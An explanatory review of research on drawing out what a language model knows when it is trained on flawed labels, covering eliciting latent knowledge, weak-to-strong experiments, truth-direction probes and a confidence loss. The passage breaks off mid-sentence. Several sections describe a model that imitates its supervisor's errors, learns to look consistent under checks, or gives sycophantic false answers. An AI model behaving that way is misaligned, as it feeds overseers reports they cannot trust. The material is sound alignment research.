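# Confidence and consistency objectives for eliciting what a model knows from weak labels

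## Training a strong model on labels from a weaker judge

Developers train language models using judgments from paid raters, who label answers as right or wrong or choose the better of two. Training then pushes the model towards answers that raters would rate highly, which works as long as the raters can tell which answers are good. When raters cannot fully check a model's work, some of their labels will be wrong, and the model may hold information that would show which ones. Since about 2021, researchers have looked for ways to train on partly wrong labels and still draw out what the model knows. One family of methods adds a reward for confidence or consistency, on the theory that a model's grasp of the truth is more confident and consistent than its representation of what a rater would say.

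Models can find errors that human reviewers miss. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checks whether the file's location begins with the characters "/safedir". The check looks right and works for most files, but it also lets through the contents of a folder named "/safedir_private", which begins with the same characters. A second model, which McAleese and colleagues had trained to criticise code, pointed out the flaw. Their critic models also found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked "flawless". More recently, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that a model found after every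 human reviewer had missed it for sixteen years.

Suppose a reviewer misses the flaw in the "/safedir" check and marks it correct. The mark becomes training data for a new model that will judge programs and is capable enough to see the flaw. The reviewer is a weak supervisor, the new model is a strong student, and the mark is a weak label.

### Reporting and imitating

A student trained on such labels could learn to report what it knows and call the program flawed. It could also learn to imitate the supervisor, predicting what the reviewer would say, and call the program correct.

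Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this into a research problem, usually called ELK. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a plan of action to compute what the camera will show next. To predict well, it has to keep track of what happens in the room, including things the camera misses. If a thief puts a fake screen in front of the lens and takes the diamond, the predictor can predict the later footage correctly only if it has inferred the theft. The owner therefore attaches a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

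Training could produce two different reporters. A "direct translator" finds whatever in the predictor's computation concerns the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" uses only the plan and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. When the fake screen is up, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

The owner cannot train on scenes like that one, since nobody has reliable labels for them. The natural plan, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization, is to train on easy scenes, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that the reporter stays honest on hard ones. On easy scenes, though, a person would correctly conclude what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and the labels cannot distinguish them. When a label is wrong, as Christiano and colleagues point out, it favours the human simulator,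 which reproduces the error, and penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make part of this precise, with code review as one of their examples. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the answer that the model's own beliefs make most probable. A student that reports is honest in this sense, so it will state falsehoods if its beliefs are false. They consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. They prove that a training procedure may produce a simulator of this evaluator if the procedure is indifferent between models that do equally well in training. The theorem does not cover a procedure that prefers one kind of model to the other for some reason beyond fit to the labels. Rewards for confidence and consistency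 are attempts to supply such a preference.

### Some vocabulary

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Finetuning trains the model further on examples of one task, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The labels on these examples can be hard, meaning true or false, or soft, meaning a probability, such as 0.7 that the program is correct.

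The usual measure of how badly a prediction fits a label is cross-entropy. If the label puts probability *q* on "true" and the student puts probability *p* on it, the loss is

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)].

The "/safedir" program has the hard label "correct", so *q* = 1. A student that gives this label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11 (using natural logarithms), while one that detects the flaw and gives it only 5% has a loss of about 3.0. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7. Finetuning on weak labels therefore seems to train the student to copy the supervisor, including its doubts and errors.

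Training a linear probe does not change the model. The experimenter runs the model on many examples, records its activations (the numbers its layers compute), and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the classifier predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

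It is hard to run experiments on tasks where people can't judge the answers, because they can't score the student model either. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) instead uses tasks with known correct labels, or ground truth, with a small model in place of the human and a large model as the more capable student. The experiment has three steps.

1. They finetune the small model on ground truth for one part of the data. It becomes the weak supervisor, and its predictions on another part become the weak labels.
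2. They finetune a large base model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They finetune the large model separately on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model knows about the task.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons between answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

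Their score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the student on 72%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that perfectly imitates its supervisor scores 0, one that does as well on weak labels as it would have on correct ones scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

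Students with the same PGR can differ in which questions they get right. If a supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, one student might keep all 60 right answers and correct 12 of the 40 mistakes. Another might get 5 of the supervisor's right answers wrong and correct 17 of the mistakes. Both score 72, but the first agrees with the supervisor on 88 questions and the second on 78. Burns and colleagues distinguish such students by also measuring agreement separately on the questions the supervisor got right and the ones it got wrong.

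"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges two ways in which using a small model in place of human supervisors may make the student's results look too good. First, a large model is pretrained on a great deal of human writing, so it should be good at predicting human judgements, but pretraining didn't similarly prepare it to predict a small model's errors. The student may therefore avoid imitating its supervisor more easily in the experiment than it will with human supervisors. Second, the pretraining text probably contained good human answers to questions much like the test questions. Knowledge that no human has ever written down could be harder to elicit.

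### The hope as an argument

With unlimited data and a student that fits its labels exactly, PGR would be 0. Expecting a higher PGR requires an assumption about what happens inside the student.

1. The strong model represents whether an answer is correct.
2. Training finds that representation more readily than it finds the model's representation of the supervisor's judgement.
3. Confidence or consistency favours it over rival features.
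4. The weak labels are good enough to point training at it.

So the student is right even where its labels are wrong.

A feature here is any property of the input that one can read from the model's internal activity, such as a text's language, its mood, or whether the model represents it as true. The feature that tracks truth is the model's truth representation. A feature's salience is how readily training finds it compared with competing features.

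Burns and colleagues offer an intuition for the claim that a truth representation exists. A model that can write complicated code should also have some idea whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to elicit what the student already knows. This is plausible, but a model might be able to find the "/safedir" flaw when asked to look and still compute no verdict on the program when merely reading it. Theoretical work tends to assume that the knowledge is already there. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, analyses how training on weak labels makes latent knowledge salient, and assumes that the strong model gained knowledge of the task in pretraining.

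The claim about salience looks like the weakest part of the argument. One reason to believe it is that direct translation may be simpler than simulating a human. To answer a question about the diamond, a direct translator needs only the part of the predictor that concerns the diamond, while a human simulator needs a working model of how people reason. If training favours simple solutions, this favours the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered this argument and found it inadequate. As the predictor grows, its concepts may drift further from human ones and the translation gets longer, but the model of a human stays the same size, so imitation eventually becomes simpler. They add that a capable predictor probably already contains a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse with little added complexity.

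Confidence and consistency objectives are meant to make the student report what it knows rather than imitate the weaker judge. The confidence loss, an added training term, rewards the student for committing to its own current answer even when it differs from the label. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a probe that gives confident and opposite answers when the same question is completed once with "yes" and once with "no". Both methods rely on the idea that the truth is determinate and never contradicts itself. But a sensible reviewer who calls a program correct will also deny that it is incorrect, so the reviewer's opinion also passes the simplest of these tests. Christiano and colleagues had anticipated a more general problem, that a bad reporter can learn to "look consistent" under whatever checks people are able to apply. They suspect that some such cheat always exists, since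 otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine what is true. They also concede that their argument is "very far from watertight", and that honesty might turn out to be the easiest way to stay consistent.

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer "yes", and gets 60 right. A student that reports the truth matches 60 of the labels, one that relies on an irrelevant feature, such as question length, matches about 50, and one that imitates the supervisor matches all 100. Training on the labels can therefore steer the student away from irrelevant features and settle which value of the truth feature means "true", but it always favours imitation over truth. A penalty on imitation can reverse that preference only if it outweighs the extra loss that an honest student incurs on the 40 wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues expect that a procedure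 with a real bias towards honesty would tolerate some wrong labels, but they say it is very hard to predict how many.

### How many truth-like features?

The argument would be easier to believe if a model had few other features that could be mistaken for truth. Collin Burns (2022) gives reasons to think this is the case in a blog post that accompanied *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, the paper that introduced CCS. The post considers a future language model that knows things no human knows.

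A language model may represent whether text is true because this helps it predict what comes next. True text tends to be followed by more true text, so a model that tracks whether a passage is true will predict its continuation better. For example, suppose a prompt lists very hard questions with their correct answers, then ends with another question. A good predictor should continue with a correct answer if it knows one, which requires it to represent that the earlier answers were correct. Neural networks also often represent useful features in a simple form, sometimes as a single direction in activation space, which a linear probe can detect.

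A model will likewise represent other features that behave like truth only if they help it predict text. "A human would think this is true" helps to predict human writing, so the model will surely represent it. "Bill Gates would think this is true" hardly ever helps, and Collin Burns expects the model not to compute it unless a prompt mentions Gates. If the model represents only a few truth-like features, a search could find them one at a time, each time looking for a feature that obeys the logic of truth and is uncorrelated with those already found. Burns guesses that one to three bits of information would then be enough to pick out the model's own beliefs from two to eight candidates. He would not be very worried even if it took ten bits, or 1,024 candidates.

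Those last bits must not come from human labels, or the original problem returns. For the simplest case, where the list contains only "what a human would say" and "what the model believes", he borrows a test from Beth Barnes. The test is to ask the model questions that no human can answer. The human feature should stay near 50/50, because a human would answer "I don't know", while the belief feature should give a confident yes or no. The test needs questions on which people would admit ignorance, so it would not work on the "/safedir" program, where the reviewer was sure of the answer. But once other questions have shown which feature is which, we can read the belief feature on that program too.

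Collin Burns calls this a rough sketch and lists several worries. A model might have superhuman knowledge that it never connects to sentences, much as the game-playing program MuZero has superhuman concepts of its games but no words for them. A model might also represent "what a misaligned AI system would say". Answers based on that representation would be just as confident on the hard questions as answers based on the model's own beliefs, so they would pass Barnes's test. Burns also suspected that the language models of 2022 had only one truth-like feature to find, roughly "what a human would say is true".

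## Whether models represent truth, and what makes a representation salient

Collin Burns suspected that the language models of 2022 represented only what a human would say is true. On easy questions, that feature agrees with the truth, with what the particular supervisor would say, and with what whoever is speaking or writing at that point in the text would say. For "Paris is in France" in an encyclopaedia, all four are "true", so a probe trained on such sentences could be detecting any of them.

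They differ on other material. Most people believe a popular myth, although it is false. A reviewer who rejects every program that lacks comments has opinions that most people don't share. A liar in a novel says things that no sensible supervisor would accept. The "/safedir" program is a harder case because many other reviewers would probably make the same mistake. If they did, only the truth would differ from the others.

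The argument for confidence and consistency objectives needs a truth representation that is separate from these rivals and more salient than the supervisor's verdict.

### What would count as evidence

It is easier to show that a probe can decode truth from a model's activations than to show that the model represents truth. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, trained probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to tell coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and conceptual puzzles. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.54 for a classifier that used only text length. Something in the activations therefore correlates with coherence, but as Lee points out, a direction that predicts a label may not represent the concept the label names, and the model may not use that direction at all.

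A stronger result would be that the probe stays correct when the model's output is wrong. This would rule out that the probe merely predicts what the model is about to say, which is often what the current speaker would say. The evidence would be stronger still if changing the activations along the probe's direction caused the model to treat a false statement as true. Elicitation doesn't strictly require this causal effect, because a probe can read a feature that the model never uses, but the effect would make it less likely that the direction is an artifact of fitting the probe.

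None of this distinguishes truth from common belief. Doing so requires questions that most people get wrong but for which the model represents the correct answer, and these are rare in the datasets researchers use.

Most of the studies below score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates the two groups well but ranks false statements above true ones.

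### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give the answer of the speaker named in the prompt, even when that answer is false. They finetuned eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct for prompts containing the name Alice and followed a systematically wrong rule for prompts containing the name Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 37 + 15 = 52 and accepts 37 + 15 = 62.

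They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to predict Alice's answers. On these prompts the model's output matches the true answer, so a probe could learn to read either one. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts reveals which it learned, because there the model gives Bob's wrong answer.

The result depended on which layer was probed. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations and passes them on. Probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but some probes in later layers matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at its best layer. This rule needs no correct labels for Bob's prompts, so it would also work where nobody has them.

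With that rule, their best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It was a supervised probe that used activations from each question completed with each of the two possible answers. In a harder test, they trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 for Bob's answers and a ceiling of 0.87 for Alice's, which is about 75% of the gap. The share varied a good deal by subject. It was 92% for judging which hemisphere a city is in, and 40% for science questions. (In two of the sets the floor and the ceiling nearly coincide, so the share means little there.)

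Mallen and colleagues suggest a use for probes that would fit the "/safedir" case. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on partly insecure code, and the model learns to write insecure code when a prompt resembles the insecure examples. A probe trained on programs that people can confidently judge might still flag insecure code in other programs.

This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer internally while outputting a wrong one. It is less informative about a student trained by a single fallible supervisor. The quirky models got correct labels on every Alice prompt, so finetuning itself rewarded them for working out the truth, whereas a student whose supervisor always misses a certain kind of flaw is never rewarded for recognizing it.

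Two further results complicate this. When the experimenters trained probes on Bob's labels and moved them to Alice's prompts, the probes didn't switch to following the output either. This suggests that the models also compute Bob's wrong answer when answering as Alice, so the rival feature is just as present as the truth. The experimenters also drew ten million probes at random, using Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each probe meant "true". Probes that separated Bob's hard questions reasonably well were fairly common among them, so a decent score doesn't show that someone has found *the* truth representation.

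### Truth directions

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied models that had not been trained to answer wrongly. It tested LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on simple, uncontroversial statements: "The city of [city] is in [country]", translations of Spanish words, comparisons of two numbers, and versions of these with "not", "and" or "or". In the two larger models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters when plotted along the two directions in which the activations varied most.

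The clusters could have reflected how probable a text is, since models are trained to estimate that. Marks and Tegmark checked this in two ways. First, they used negated statements, which reverse the usual relationship between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Second, they trained probes on text with no factual content to tell likely endings from unlikely ones. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes must have been detecting something other than probability.

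Probes trained on one subject also worked on others. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, a probe trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites was more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

For the causal test, they used the vector from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones. They asked the model to label translations TRUE or FALSE and added this vector while it processed a false one. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statement as it normally is in true ones. With a vector taken from statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. Subtracting the vector while the model processed true statements scored 0.97. A direction fitted by logistic regression, the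 usual way to train a linear probe, classified the translations about equally well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the model uses the probe's direction.

One control weakens this result slightly. The direction that separates likely from unlikely text classifies truth poorly, yet it also had a sizeable effect (0.70 and 0.54). Marks and Tegmark call this surprising, but point out that truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the translation set, which may explain it. If so, the causal test should have used statements that are true but unlikely, or false but likely.

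Collin Burns proposed that a model trained only to predict text would arrange true and false statements along a line because true text tends to follow true text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen in a very small, one-layer model. The training data put true statements next to other true statements, and false next to false. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, then took much longer to learn to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. The paper also reports a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

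None of this can distinguish truth from consensus, because everyone agrees on facts such as the location of Paris. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their directions might represent "commonly believed" or "verifiable" rather than truth.

### Negation, counting and flattery

That worry goes back to Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose objection Marks and Tegmark set out to answer. Levinstein and Herrmann had tested an earlier group's probes and found that they failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe that tracks truth should handle negation, so these probes may have been tracking something correlated with truth instead, such as how closely two names are associated. Because Paris and France are closely associated, such a probe would correctly accept "Paris is in France" but wrongly accept "Paris is not in France".

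Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probe failures to the models instead of the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with both Llama-2-13B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. On this account, only more capable models have a consistent truth direction. However, the paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar.

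As a control, they also trained the same probes on one topic using Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the separation didn't come from the probes alone.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) offer a different explanation for the trouble with negation, which is that it depends on the layer probed. They trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But at layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, labeling true statements false and false ones true. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both. Early layers seem to hold a feature that flips when a "not" appears, with a general truth direction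 becoming dominant later. At layer 12 the two account for about equal shares of the variation between true and false statements. Bao and colleagues probed their 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13, so some of the failures they attribute to the models may be due to their choice of layer.

Poulis and colleagues' results on harder questions are more worrying for elicitation. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, so the information was there. A probe trained on statements with only two cities, which a model can check without really counting, scored 0.57 on the five-city statements. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. They didn't check whether the models could answer these questions at all, and an 8-billion-parameter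 model may be unable to do three-step arithmetic without writing anything down. Inability doesn't explain the counting result, though, because a probe could read the answer when it had the right training labels. On that task, easy-to-hard generalization failed even though the model had the knowledge.

Probes trained on simple statements sometimes work on harder material. Bao and colleagues tested such probes on two standard sets of questions, one of exam questions and one of trivia. The probes did better than chance on both, and on the exam questions they generally beat probes trained on exam questions. When the team sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B, 55% were correct, compared with 64% of the answers that a probe accepted. That is a real improvement, but still far from recovering what the model knows.

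How a model represents truth also depends on whether the prompt asks about it. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were almost perpendicular. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to facts about cities with the question in front, but only weakly without it. So a model that has only read the "/safedir" program may represent the program's correctness differently from one that is about to judge it.

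These results could mean that models have many separate notions of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others but failed on two kinds of lying.

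One was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked again with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie and an unchanged answer as honest. Probes trained on ordinary truths barely separated the two, with AUROCs of around 0.55. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate may have changed its mind rather than lied, but a developer who wants to know what it would have concluded without the user's opinion has a problem either way. A similar problem arises when the model can predict its supervisor's opinion.

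For the other kind of lying, they told the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects false statements, so they counted true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked whether the speaker was doing what the user expected should score near 1. The probes again scored near 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently.

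Yet a probe trained on all these kinds of material together did well on each of them. So a general direction exists, but training on the narrower sets hadn't found it. This supports the claim that models represent truth, but weakens the claim that training will find that representation. To find the general direction, Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of every kind of lie they wanted to catch, including the kinds where the user's opinion differs from the model's own conclusion, and a weak supervisor can't supply those examples.

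It is also unclear whether models use the general direction. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along it, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions over incorrect ones, while most of the specialised directions made it slightly better. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that the probe assembles from specialised directions, and that only the specialised directions affect what the model says. *The Geometry of Truth* found much larger effects, but on a different task, labelling statements as true or false. A feature might matter for judging statements but hardly affect how the model answers questions.

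There is strong evidence that models hold information about truth, at least for simple statements and for open models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the evidence that they hold a single truth feature, clearly separate from human consensus, is much weaker. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, and they wonder what such probes would do on a system that knows more than people.

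### Measuring salience

Researchers can't observe before training which feature a student model will most easily learn to use, so they rely on proxies for salience, which don't always agree.

If a model does a task well when simply prompted, the relevant knowledge must be easy to reach. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of their language tasks, using prompts with either no examples or five correctly labeled ones. Both kinds of prompt worked badly for most model sizes but sharply better for the largest. With five examples, the largest models were competitive with finetuned models on many tasks. Accuracy fell when a weak supervisor labeled the examples, but the largest models still did about as well as models finetuned on weak labels, or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. Burns and colleagues suspect that similar questions in the pretraining text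 help prompting more than finetuning.

**Linear decodability.** If a linear probe does as well as finetuning the whole model, the model already represents the task in a simple form. Burns and colleagues compared the two methods on a subset of their language tasks and got the average accuracies below.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, correct labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
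| Finetuning on correct labels | 82% |

The base model's activations therefore didn't hold the full answer in linear form. Finetuning on partly wrong labels closed 60% of the gap between the probe and full finetuning. Finetuning on weak labels and then probing also clearly beat ordinary finetuning on weak labels, so weak training had made the truth easier to recover from the student's activations than from its answers. However, the final probe used correct labels, which are missing in the intended use. Burns and colleagues also probed only the last layer, where results from the quirky models suggest a probe is more likely to pick up what the model is about to say.

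Marks and Tegmark call a feature salient if activations vary a lot along its direction. For a direction *u* of length 1 and activations with covariance matrix Σ, this variance is *u*ᵀΣ*u*. The definition is useful because some searches without labels look for high-variance directions. Suppose a dataset mixes plain statements with negated ones, and the model represents both truth and close association. The direction of greatest variance will separate true from false statements the same way in both halves if truth varies much more than association, and in opposite ways if association varies much more. Something similar happened with number comparisons. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

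Variance also seems to determine whether a probe will transfer. Ying and colleagues used the angle between two datasets' probe directions to predict how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on the other. The ordinary angle explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. When they weighted each dimension by how much the test activations varied along it, the angle explained 98%.

But variance depends on the data. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets so that little besides truth would vary within each one. In ordinary documents, topic and style would presumably vary far more than truth, so the truth feature would no longer stand out, even in the same model.

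One could also measure salience by counting how many correct labels a learner needs before it does well on new questions. A feature that takes five examples to learn is more salient than one that takes five thousand. This measure is closer to what matters in training than variance is, but it depends on the learner as well as the model.

**Description length.** A learner can have a prior, which is a preference among features before it has any labels. One way to express this preference is to count the bits needed to specify each feature and favor those that need fewer. Christiano and colleagues argued this way when they asked whether direct translation is simpler than simulating a person.

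A small calculation shows what such a preference can achieve. Let the truth take *L*ₜ bits to specify and the supervisor's verdict *L*ₛ bits. Suppose the supervisor labels *n* questions and gets a fraction *ε* of them wrong. A learner that settles on the truth must also record which labels are exceptions, which costs about *nH*(*ε*) bits, where

*H*(*ε*) = −*ε* log₂ *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*).

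A learner that settles on the supervisor's verdict has no exceptions to record. Truth therefore gives the shorter total description only while

*nH*(*ε*) < *L*ₛ − *L*ₜ.

If truth is 100 bits simpler and the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, the learner chooses truth up to about 210 labels. If the supervisor is wrong 40% of the time, it does so only up to about 100. The 100 bits are invented, and real finetuning doesn't work like this learner, but the example shows that enough labels can lead a learner to imitate the supervisor even when truth is more salient. It also shows why the pattern of the supervisor's errors matters so much, since *L*ₛ is very large when the errors are patternless and small when they follow a simple rule.

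### Salience as an explanation

If salience helps, making a task more salient should improve what a student learns from weak labels. Burns and colleagues tested this on the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT, where ordinary finetuning on weak labels had recovered only about 10% of the gap. Before training on the weak labels, they finetuned the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, without using the preference labels. The data included even the replies that raters had ranked worst, so in principle this step revealed no information about the preferences. It raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training and improved too.

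Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so training on them may have leaked information to the student about what good replies look like. A larger problem is that the experiment never measured salience. The researchers expected extra training on the text to make the task more salient, and the improvement in PGR is consistent with that. It is also consistent with several other explanations, such as the student getting better at reading this kind of conversation in a way that helps more when labels are poor.

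Salience is often inferred from the outcome it is supposed to explain. If a student model learns the truth, researchers conclude that truth was salient, and if it learns something else, they conclude that the other thing was more salient. For example, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, planted irrelevant features in their data and hypothesised that the most damaging ones were the most salient to the model. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the damage is the only sign of salience, so it can't also count as evidence that salience causes damage. Because this reasoning fits every outcome, it can't predict failures. Burns and colleagues listed a good definition of salience among their open questions.

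An experimenter could avoid this problem by measuring salience before any training on weak labels. They would test how easily the truth, the supervisor's verdict and any other rival they can think of can be decoded from the base model on the actual training questions. They would then predict which feature the student will learn, train the student, and check the prediction. All the rivals need measuring because salience is relative. The 72% in the table above describes only the truth, and the model might have represented the supervisor's verdict more clearly or hardly at all. Larger students copy fewer of a small supervisor's errors, which hints that they hardly represent its verdict, but this result was also observed after training. Experiments that use a small model as the supervisor already have both the correct labels and the weak ones, which is all the data this test requires.

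A measurement taken before training may still become inaccurate, because training can change how a model represents truth. Burns and colleagues found that finetuning students on weak labels made the truth more linearly represented in them. Training a base model to be a chat assistant seems to make truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues report that probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth detected these answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version.

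## Rewarding a student for confidence in its own answers

Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss to ordinary finetuning. This loss doesn't require first locating a truth representation, and it improves the student if the student is right more often than the supervisor on questions where they disagree.

### How the loss works

As before, *q* is the weak label's probability for "true", and *p* is the student's. Training repeats three steps for each example.

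1. Harden the student's answer. Set *h* = 1 if *p* is above a threshold *t*, and *h* = 0 otherwise.
2. Mix the hardened answer with the weak label to get a target, *y* = (1 − *α*)*q* + *αh*, where the weight *α* lies between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the student to reduce its cross-entropy against *y*.

This is equivalent to adding two losses, one against the weak label with weight 1 − *α* and one against the student's own hardened answer with weight *α*.

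Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that the "/safedir" program is flawed at 0.3, the student puts it at 0.9, and *α* is 0.75. The target is 0.3 in ordinary finetuning and 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 with the confidence loss. Each update moves the student's log-odds roughly in proportion to the target minus *p*, which is −0.6 in ordinary finetuning and −0.075 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss therefore makes the downward update about eight times smaller. It also stops lowering *p* at 0.825, where the student still classifies the program as flawed.

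The student's disagreement survives if the target stays on its side of one half. For a student that answers "true", this requires

*α* + (1 − *α*)*q* > 1/2.

With *α* = 0.75, this always holds. With *α* = 0.5, it holds unless the supervisor is completely certain (*q* = 0), in which case the target is exactly one half. With *q* = 0.3, as in the reviewer's case, any *α* above about 0.29 is enough.

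Burns and colleagues start with *α* at 0 and raise it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. Early training therefore follows the weak labels, from which the student learns what the task is. In the example, *α* passes 0.29 after about 8% of training if its final value is 0.75, and after about 11% if it is 0.5. If the student has already adopted the supervisor's answer by then, its hardened answer is "false", the target drops to 0.075, and the loss from then on reinforces the supervisor's mistake.

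The loss also preserves the student's mistakes. If the student assigns a probability of 0.1 to a true statement that the supervisor correctly labels 0.7, the target is 0.175 and the student stays wrong. So the method improves accuracy only if the student is right in most of the disagreements it preserves, which depends on how well the student's confidence tracks the truth.

### Half of every batch counts as true

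The example used a threshold of one half, but Burns and colleagues choose the threshold separately for each batch, the group of examples that training processes together, so that exactly half of the batch counts as true. This choice uses their knowledge that the datasets contain about equal numbers of true and false answers. It also prevents a student that drifts towards answering "true" to everything from hardening all its answers to "true" and then training on them, which would reinforce the drift. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

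The same rule produces wrong targets when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose a batch has ten statements, nine of them true, and the student gives the true ones probabilities between 0.70 and 0.97 and the false one 0.05. The rule counts the five highest as true and the other five as false, although four of those five are true. With *α* = 0.75, the target for those four is at most 0.25, even if the weak label puts a probability of 1 on "true". Training then pushes the student towards the wrong answer on statements that it and the supervisor both got right.

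Burns and colleagues report negative results with confidence losses on highly unbalanced data, and also when they left out the balancing. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the share of true answers from the weak supervisor's predictions. In the batch of ten, a supervisor that labels nine statements true would then put the threshold in the right place. This assumes that the supervisor gets the overall proportion right. If a reviewer accepts too many programs, the student can still correct individual verdicts, but its hardened answers will contain as many acceptances as the reviewer's.

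### Older methods and close relatives

The confidence loss resembles several techniques for learning from few or unreliable labels. One is entropy minimization, which Burns and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Grandvalet and Bengio. It penalizes the student's entropy,

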